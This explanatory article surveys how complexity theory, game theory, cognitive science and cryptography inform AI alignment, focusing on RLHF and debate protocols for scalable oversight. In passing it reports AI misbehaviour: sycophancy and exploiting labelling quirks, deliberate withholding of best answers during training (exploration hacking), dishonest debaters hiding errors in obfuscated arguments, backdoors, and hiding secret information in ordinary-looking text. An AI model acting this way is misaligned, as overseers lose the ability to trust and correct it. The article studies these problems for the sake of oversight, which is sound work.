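# Complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography as sources of AI alignment research

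## The alignment problem and the disciplines asked to help with it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The problem arises because a modern system, such as a chatbot, learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by programmers. Most alignment research belongs to machine learning, but since the mid-2010s researchers and funders have also asked other disciplines for help, especially computational complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), game theory and economics, cognitive science, and cryptography.

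Writing the intention down as a rule works badly even for simple machines. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets its specification, but they cannot prove that the specification was the right one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Broader tasks are even harder to specify. Russell and colleagues conclude that capturing an entire body of law in a numerical goal is far out of reach and would be unsatisfactory anyway, since lawmakers count on people to interpret the law case by case.

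The alternative is to treat the intention as something to learn. People answer many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, a model learns to predict their answers, and engineers optimise the AI system to do well according to that model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) sets out this approach. According to *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, most AI companies now use a version of it to keep their language models safe.

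### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. A video game has a score that can serve as the reward. An answer to a question about tax or bereavement has none, and paying people to mark every attempt would cost too much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by fitting a second model to a limited number of human judgements and letting that model hand out the reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the model its researchers presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

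1. Engineers take a language model that can already continue a text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They compare answers because the marks people give to single answers tend to be inconsistent.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to those choices. It is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score of the answer.
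4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

The method saves human effort because nobody needs to read the answers in the last step. A team can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and refitting the reward model to them.

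Getting from choices to scores takes a formula. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

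Engineers observe only the raters' choices, not the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

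Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1952, in a paper on ranking by paired comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) credit both that paper and a rule of choice from the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. Their raters watched two short film clips of an agent's behaviour and picked one, called it a tie, or said they could not compare the two. The team left out the pairs that raters could not compare. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This correction lowers the 73% above to 71% and limits the prediction to at most 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

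The standard method of alignment is therefore partly borrowed from statistics and psychometrics, the measurement of mental quantities such as preference. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) points out that engineers often use the penalty just described without any reference to Bradley and Terry.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions that came with the borrowed preference model: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single score for each answer determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others, whoever did the rating. In practice, raters often violate these assumptions. For example, one person may prefer the more accurate answer and another the kinder one, and a single score has to average their preferences in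 some way.

Raters can disagree widely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labellers they had hired 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still rates the formula a useful approximation that often works well. A formula can predict most choices correctly even if its assumptions are false, but problems arise when a system optimises hard against the choices it predicts wrongly.

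RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters approve of, and approval is only a proxy for what people intend. Russell and colleagues expected capable systems to show something like Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Ziegler and colleagues reported that training gave their own models an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling process. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear are a familiar example, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* as evidence that current training yields "fragile, shallow alignment". They were proposing a workshop to recruit cognitive scientists, so they had a reason to put the point strongly, but the behaviour is well documented.

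Even with a perfect reward model, a system could misbehave in situations its training examples don't cover. Those examples cover only a small share of the situations it will meet, and UK AISI observes that infinitely many functions fit the same examples but differ everywhere else. Voudouris and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and it then misbehaved in a wide variety of settings.

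### When the model knows more than the judge

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and for some questions they cannot. Irving and Askell give two examples: deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system for a city, which takes more computation than a person can do. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* adds a case that is already common, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

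Adding raters averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that lean the same way. If 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the Bradley-Terry model will score the wrong answer about 0.4 higher, and a million more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. Training then rewards the model more for fluent errors than for clumsy right answers. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* makes the same point about human bias in general, noting that it is highly correlated across judges and across time and so does not behave like independent error.

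A system can mislead its judges in this way without intending to deceive them. Irving and Askell note that a system learning only from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. They expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable, partly because advanced systems will take on more important tasks and partly because their answers may sound plausible but be wrong in ways that are hard to spot.

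Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging AI work that people cannot judge unaided. They aim to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people make reliably. A rater might get help from another AI model, or might judge a debate between two strong models about the answer. Whether any such scheme works is an open question, and much of the question falls outside machine learning. Complexity theorists have long studied when a weak checker can trust a strong and possibly dishonest prover. Economists study when a better-informed party has reason to tell the truth. Psychologists know a good deal about where human judgement goes wrong, and cryptographers about what one party can conceal from another.

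Researchers must first decide what counts as the right answer when the judge does not know it. Irving and Askell suggest the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out to them, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell concede that this may not be well defined for actual people, whose moral judgements do not come from a rational core obscured by error, and they expect people to still disagree on some questions after such reflection.

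### Who has called for which disciplines

Russell and colleagues drafted their priorities with input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and *AI Magazine* published them that year. An open letter in support collected over 8,000 signatures. Russell and colleagues described the research as "by necessity interdisciplinary" because it involves society as well as AI, and they named economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). The priorities are broad, and much of the list concerns unemployment, liability for driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Those closest to alignment are in the long-term half, where they recommend work on inferring people's preferences from behaviour, on containing untrustworthy systems, and on systems that do not resist being switched off.

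Irving and Askell made a narrower request, for help with experiments on people. They argued that people do not answer every question about their values accurately, so alignment involves uncertainty about human reasoning, emotion and bias as well as about machine learning. Only experiments on people, they argued, can reduce the uncertainty about humans. Most AI safety researchers had no training in designing such experiments, so Irving and Askell wanted experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists, among others. Their announcement of the paper on OpenAI's website advertised full-time posts for social scientists.

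The most detailed request for help is the research agenda of the Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI leads. The British government announced the fund on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *Our priority research areas* explains that UK AISI divided the agenda's questions by discipline so that specialists can go straight to the part they know. UK AISI hopes that many gaps in existing alignment proposals will turn out to be well-defined problems in older fields, which people new to alignment could work on in parallel. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers eleven areas. Four are complexity theory, economics and game theory, cognitive science, and information theory and cryptography, and most of the other seven are in machine learning or close to it.

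OpenAI named the same four fields in February 2026, when it announced a grant to the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company argued that laboratories like itself are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wanted outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" because today's dominant methods might not scale as expected.

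These calls are less independent of one another than they look. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2019 paper while at OpenAI and was chief scientist of UK AISI when it launched the Alignment Project. The four fields OpenAI named are examples from the fund's list. Two of the five people behind the workshop proposal on cognitive science work at UK AISI. When it announced the agenda, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. It also admitted that many of the questions concern debate and scalable oversight because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those. The agreement therefore reflects what one well-connected group of researchers believes is missing, and whether they are right depends on what the borrowed ideas have achieved.

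The table shows what UK AISI expects of the four fields. It draws on the agenda's pages on complexity theory and cognitive science, and on UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* and *Information Theory and Cryptography*.

| Field | What it should supply | One of the open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Computational complexity theory | Conditions under which weak overseers can supervise stronger systems, proofs of where they cannot, and bounds on the error | For which problems can a limited but trusted verifier get guaranteed results from a stronger, untrusted prover? |
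| Economics and game theory | Incentives and rules that lead a strategic AI system to behave as intended, even if it can do things its designers did not foresee | If a system is trying to mislead its overseer, would restricting the form of its messages make it reveal more? |
| Cognitive science | An account of the errors and limits of human supervision, and ways to reduce them | Should a judgement count for more in training when the rater is more confident? |
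| Information theory and cryptography | Limits on what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their behaviour | How much secret information can a model encode in ordinary-looking text, and does paraphrasing remove it? |

### Four kinds of contribution

The entries in the table mix several sorts of help. It is worth keeping them apart, because they succeed and fail in different ways.

A discipline can help by stating a problem formally. UK AISI, for example, restates scalable oversight as a question about a trusted verifier with limited computing power dealing with a more powerful prover. This gives mathematicians a problem they can work on, which the general worry that AI might outgrow its supervisors does not. But a formal statement can leave out what mattered. Russell and colleagues describe the typical theorem about an AI system as having the form "if the environment satisfies these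 assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Such a theorem can be correct but useless if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are not what people wanted.

A field can also supply a training or oversight method, such as RLHF, that somebody can carry out. The practical test is whether the method makes real systems behave better without requiring more resources than developers will commit.

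Another kind of result is a proof that something cannot be done. UK AISI raises the possibility that nobody can detect a backdoor, behaviour hidden in a model that appears only on particular inputs, until the model receives one of those inputs. A proof of that would be bad news, but it would let people stop looking for a general detector and work on other defences. It would hold only for the kinds of model and search that it covers, so its assumptions would matter as much as its conclusion.

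The last kind is a way to measure. The agreement rates that Ziegler and colleagues reported are a modest example. More ambitiously, UK AISI asks, in its questions on benchmark design, for test problems that realistically stand in for future alignment problems and on which larger models do no better than small ones, or do worse. A measure is good if it tracks what it is meant to track, and using it can change whether it does. Bradley and Terry offered a way to get scores from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues made it part of a training method by optimising a system against the scores. Small errors in the scores do little harm when the things being ranked stay the same, but they do more when training searches for whatever scores highest.

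## Complexity theory: how a weak judge can check a stronger debater

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They look at how the number of steps grows as the question gets longer. If it grows like a fixed power of the length, such as the square or the cube, the growth is polynomial and theorists treat the problem as tractable. If it doubles with each extra symbol, no computer can keep up for long. Work on scalable oversight mostly uses three classes of problem:

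- P contains the problems a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as deciding whether a number is prime.
- NP contains the problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomially many steps, even if finding the proof takes far longer. Anyone can check that a finished school timetable has no clashes, but finding such a timetable may be very hard.
- PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

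Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Most theorists believe each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. A common example is a colour-blind verifier who holds a red ball and a green ball. The prover claims that the colours differ. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees a difference always answers correctly, but one who sees none has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a prover.

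### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this line of work into a proposal for training AI systems. The game has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
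4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum, so neither side can gain by helping the other.

The two systems can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, users can take the model's answer without running a debate. Irving and colleagues suggest using a reward model to judge most debates to save human time.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. At each turn, the speaker has a strong incentive to attack the weakest point. A debater who abandons the line of argument,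 say by switching to Hawaii, loses.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as something to test in each setting. Their proof covers an idealised version of debate, in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. On its own, the algorithm can answer questions in P. If one AI system supplies a proof for it to check, it can answer questions in NP. With two statements, it can judge whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob, which covers a still larger class. With polynomially many statements, the class is PSPACE. The proof is short because theorists already knew that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a question about who wins a game in which two players alternate moves. If both sides play optimally, the winner's answer is correct.

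### Counting defects in 1,024 pages

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many defects are in a 1,024-page technical manual. The judge can recognise a defect but has time to read only one page. The true number is 36, and Alice says 37.

The rules make Alice divide her total between the two halves of the manual. She says 19 for pages 1 to 512 and 18 for pages 513 to 1,024, and the judge checks that these add up to 37. At least one count must be wrong, since the correct counts would add up to 36. The true counts are 19 and 17, so Bob disputes the second half. Alice then has to divide her 18 between pages 513 to 768 and pages 769 to 1,024, and Bob again picks a half with a wrong count. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds a single page is left. Suppose it is page 700, where Alice has claimed one defect. The judge reads the page, finds none and declares Bob the winner.

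If Alice had said 36 and given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick, and the judge would have confirmed her count on whichever page Bob chose. Doubling the length of the manual adds only one round, so a manual of about a million pages would take 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving trick to count prime numbers. To settle how many numbers of up to 200 binary digits are prime, the judge does about 200 additions and tests one number. But the debaters have to know the counts, and the best method the paper cites would take about 2^100 steps, or 10^30. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computation. It shows what a judge could check if both sides played perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy. Real debaters have limited computation, and in the manual example Bob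 can find the wrong half only if he has counted the defects himself.

The second debater makes up for not being able to look inside the human judge. Shamir's theorem shows that a single prover can handle the same problems as two debaters, but its verifier works from the exact instructions of the disputed computation, and nobody has such instructions for human judgement. Theorists model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the 2018 result on debate still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, but Shamir's does not.

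### Debaters with limited computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, required the honest debater to win using polynomial computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. In their simplest protocol, which doesn't use halving, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. In the manual example, Alice would list a count for each page, and Bob would read the manual and name a page whose count he disputes. Neither would do much more work than reading the manual once.

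If the computation takes T steps, each honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. For a million-step computation, log T is about 20, so an honest debater does 20 times the work of solving the problem, give or take a constant factor. The protocol relies on cross-examination, in which the judge or the opponent questions a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. A dishonest debater then has to give consistent answers across copies that cannot communicate.

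Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for questions that people do not always answer the same way. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would agree it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

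The number of human answers in this version grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the raters' answers. If shifting the probability of every human answer by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by two, K is 2. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps. The method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, so well below 1,000 for a million steps.

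A constant can also be large. With K equal to 1, the sample size in the published protocol is about 20 million human answers for one disputed step. This figure is not an estimate of how many answers would be needed in practice, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving a rate of growth, and the version they verified with proof-checking software uses different constants. But the theorem alone does not show that the method is practical.

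The more serious limitation is that Alice has to write out a full argument that a person could check from beginning to end. An AI system may reach a conclusion by a short route that people cannot follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version can then be too long for the system to produce. The halving protocol avoids this because the debaters write out only the branch in dispute, which is why researchers kept returning to recursive debate, in which the debaters break a claim into subclaims, pick one and break it up again.

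### Errors that nobody can locate

Suppose Bob knows that Alice's total for the manual is wrong but cannot tell which half contains the error. If the error is on a single page and he guesses in each of the ten rounds, he reaches that page once in 1,024 debates, and Alice wins the rest.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happens in practice. Their team had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where it is. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and checking 100 different steps has a 10% chance. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance.

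The judge can't reliably tell whether a complaint about a hidden error is true. The obfuscated argument has only one wrong step in 1,000, so a judge who checks a few steps will probably find no error, just as with a sound argument. An honest Bob can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who always believes the complaint will reject every long argument, while one who always dismisses it will accept false arguments if they are long enough.

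Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause real trouble, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

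Their recipe for such an argument starts with a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if your answer is wrong. You argue that the subclaim is true and supports your answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, you are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust limited debaters only on conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can also use randomness. Debate might then let people verify arguments too long to follow unaided, but only if those arguments are short compared with the computation spent on training. The evidence came from people looking for weaknesses in the rules, not from AI systems trained to win, but it does show that the problem also occurs outside cryptography.

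### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve Bob of the need to find the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator, and his only job is to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
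2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that settle it under a rule agreed in advance, such as "all must hold" or "the majority decides".
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and the agreed rule turns the answers into 1 or 0 for the claim. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing.
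5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players go back to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim at stake.
6. At the last level a human judge answers the subclaim, and that answer takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 30% and Alice says that is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims then imply 80%, she gains 0.5 on average. Bob therefore loses when he contradicts himself or, at the end, the judge, but only if Alice can tell whether his probability is too high or too low.

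The earlier 1,000-step argument can be arranged in three levels, with each claim split into ten subclaims. One of the 1,000 steps is false, but nobody can locate it. Bob knows that the main claim is false and gives it a probability of 0%. When Alice presents the first ten subclaims, he says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each 90%. The main claim needs all ten to be true, so these probabilities are consistent with his 0%, and Alice earns nothing. He gives each subclaim 99% on the second level and 99.9% on the third. Alice says that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 each time the judge finds the step true, which happens 999 times out of 1,000, and loses 0.999 the one time the judge finds it false, so on average she earns nothing.

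However, Bob can also use the same probabilities to cheat. If all 1,000 steps are true and Alice is honest, Bob's opening 0% is as wrong as it could be, but he has spread the error over so many steps that he loses only 0.001 when the judge answers.

#### Stability

To stop this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable ("rho-stable") if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. When the conclusion requires all ten subclaims to hold, ρ is 10. When a majority of studies decides and two-thirds of them support the claim, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

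The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, the opening reward is 1/256, the comparisons in step 4 count for 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human judgement counts for 1. Bob can shrink his error by at most a factor of four per level without contradicting himself, and the stakes grow by the same factor, so spreading a lie over several levels no longer reduces his penalty. If he starts with a completely false probability, he gains 1/256 and later loses at least 1/64.

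#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of breaking up the problem, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any strategy Bob uses, where d is the number of levels. It also shows that for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to at most that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. False answers therefore reduce her average payoff, even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaw.

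In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The theorem concerns a variant called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. At this equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that training update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. They also say developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether the training had worked.

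Three researchers who later joined as authors found that the 2025 preprint's definition of stability invalidated its main theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, measures the error in each subclaim by its overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on the answers to other subclaims.

#### What it costs

Bob needs at most on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η² operations, where q is the number of subclaims per level and n is the length of the question. Each operation may involve a call to Alice's model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true in the sense used in complexity theory, that it grows polynomially as long as q stays fixed.

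Suppose Alice offers five subclaims per level, four of which hold, and the majority decides, so that ρ is 2. With ten levels and at most 5% wrong answers, the formula gives about 7 × 10^17 operations for each unit of question length, not counting the constant that the notation hides. The whole argument has fewer than 10 million final steps, so checking them all would take far less computation. As arguments get deeper, Bob eventually needs fewer operations than a full check would, but only if q is greater than ρ². A vote among 99 studies, the kind of argument that stability suits best, would put a factor of 2^297 into the formula unless Alice arranged the studies in small groups. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might need much less computation, though no one has shown that it would.

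The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob's strategy. It builds the strategy in steps, and each step requires knowing the right answers, which would take exponential computation. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but developers have to hope that ordinary training finds it. UK AISI suspects that the exponential computation is unavoidable and has asked theorists to prove this or find natural conditions under which it can be avoided.

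### Testing the assumptions

Evidence is most useful when its errors are independent. UK AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. The warning was about the earlier proof, which relied on separate evidence to get stability. The corrected definition allows for errors that occur together, which makes firm conclusions harder to reach. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that they overturn the majority is about 0.02%. If they are correlated in the worst possible way, it is about 39%. The theorem must hold in that worst case, so Alice can give a firm conclusion only if each paper is very reliable.

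Alice also needs accurate probabilities, because she wins by pursuing the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong, and she has to know the right answers to find it. UK AISI lists loosening this requirement as an open problem. The judge may need to be very precise too. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a final step to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. UK AISI also notes that the theorem guarantees nothing about what Alice will say on questions whose answers nobody can establish, and would like a weaker guarantee that she gives her honest best guess.

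Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to have more computation than Alice. This is a difficulty if both are copies of a company's most capable model, although Bob could be given longer to think. UK AISI has asked for protocols in which Bob needs less computation.

The theorem treats the human judge's answer at the end of the debate as the truth. If the judge reliably misses one kind of defect, even a perfectly played debate about the manual can end on a page with that defect, and training will teach Alice to steer towards such pages. UK AISI asks whether the estimator could block questions that exploit a known human bias, but nobody has yet shown how.

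Real arguments are rarely stable throughout, because someone usually has to interpret the question before collecting evidence, and a wrong interpretation undermines every later step. According to UK AISI, the original theorems treated such fragile steps as known to both players, which is unrealistic when they argue in ordinary language. UK AISI also worries about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. The equilibrium does not rule this out because it assumes that both sides are trying to win.

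### New protocols in 2026

Li, Xun and colleagues, who corrected the proof, later simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) by dropping Bob's probabilities. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most, and Alice has to defend it in the same way, and so on until a person judges the last subclaim.

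Bob does not need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim but fewer than half do, at least 17 of her 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob will find a false one about a quarter of the time by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one false subclaim is enough to overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, comes from an older branch of complexity theory and equals ρ.

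| How the subclaims settle the claim | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate of three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| All of 10 must hold | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

A 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie is enough if the debate is easy to repeat. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied, and 293 debates catch a lie with 99% probability. That takes 293 human judgements, one per debate, while the full argument has 970,299 final claims. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier theorem covers only the average over many. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

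They also proved that no protocol can do much better while the judge remains a black box. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold, Bob and the judge would together have to check at least 980 of them to be right 99% of the time. The problem that Barnes and Christiano found therefore remains. The new protocols avoid it by rejecting arguments that are open to it, including honest ones such as most long mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that fails if any one of many fuzzy judgements is wrong. For mathematics, the paper on prover-estimator debate suggests asking for proofs that a computer can check.

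Chen and colleagues reached a similar restriction while developing an alternative to debate. They object that debate needs two equally able models and a reason for one of them to be truthful, and neither may exist in practice, so their protocols use a single prover. The main ones work for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If that fraction is 1%, the most efficient protocol needs on the order of 100 human answers, however long the computation is. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can cover every computation that consults an oracle. To make a task robust, they suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this does not remove shared biases.

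*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's time by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, even a judge who can toss coins must read a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to log n. This lower bound is modest, since doubling the input raises it by only a fixed amount.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a debater misleads with true statements by choosing how to frame them. The judge may then reach the correct verdict on the claim and still be left with a false impression. Barnes and Christiano had seen a similar problem in their experiments and added a rule that let debaters argue about which answer the statements as a whole supported. Such a rule helps only if it would change the judge's verdict, so it does nothing about a true claim that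 leads people to a bad decision.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would have to show that training had brought the models close to the equilibrium, that they would behave the same way once deployed, and that the remaining errors would do no serious harm. The theorems do not establish any of these. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to the theory, because a winning honest strategy is of little use if training does not find it.

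In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving tried to write out the whole argument. They divide a claim about an AI system's safety into subclaims, each with supporting evidence or an explanation of what evidence is missing. Where the subclaims do not logically imply the claim above them, a further statement has to explain why they are enough. They also list possible objections and how a developer might answer them. They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", even though Irving, who co-authored the 2018, 2023 and 2025 protocols, had reason to favour debate. The sketch was still useful as a list of gaps, and it became the basis for the alignment part of UK AISI's research agenda.

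Specialists in conventional safety engineering may want alignment safety cases to start earlier, as well as use better techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for mostly justifying systems that are already built. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life, to identify hazards and reduce them while the design can still change.

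## Experiments with debate and with trained provers

A safety case based on debate would need evidence that judges reach better verdicts after hearing both sides, and that models trained to win debates give more accurate answers. Irving and colleagues tested the first claim on image classification in 2018, and Barnes and Christiano's team later tested it by having people debate physics questions. Most of the evidence on the second claim dates from 2026.

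### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Several experiments from 2022 to 2024 used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. A judge who has not read the passage stands in for a person who knows less than the AI system. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text.

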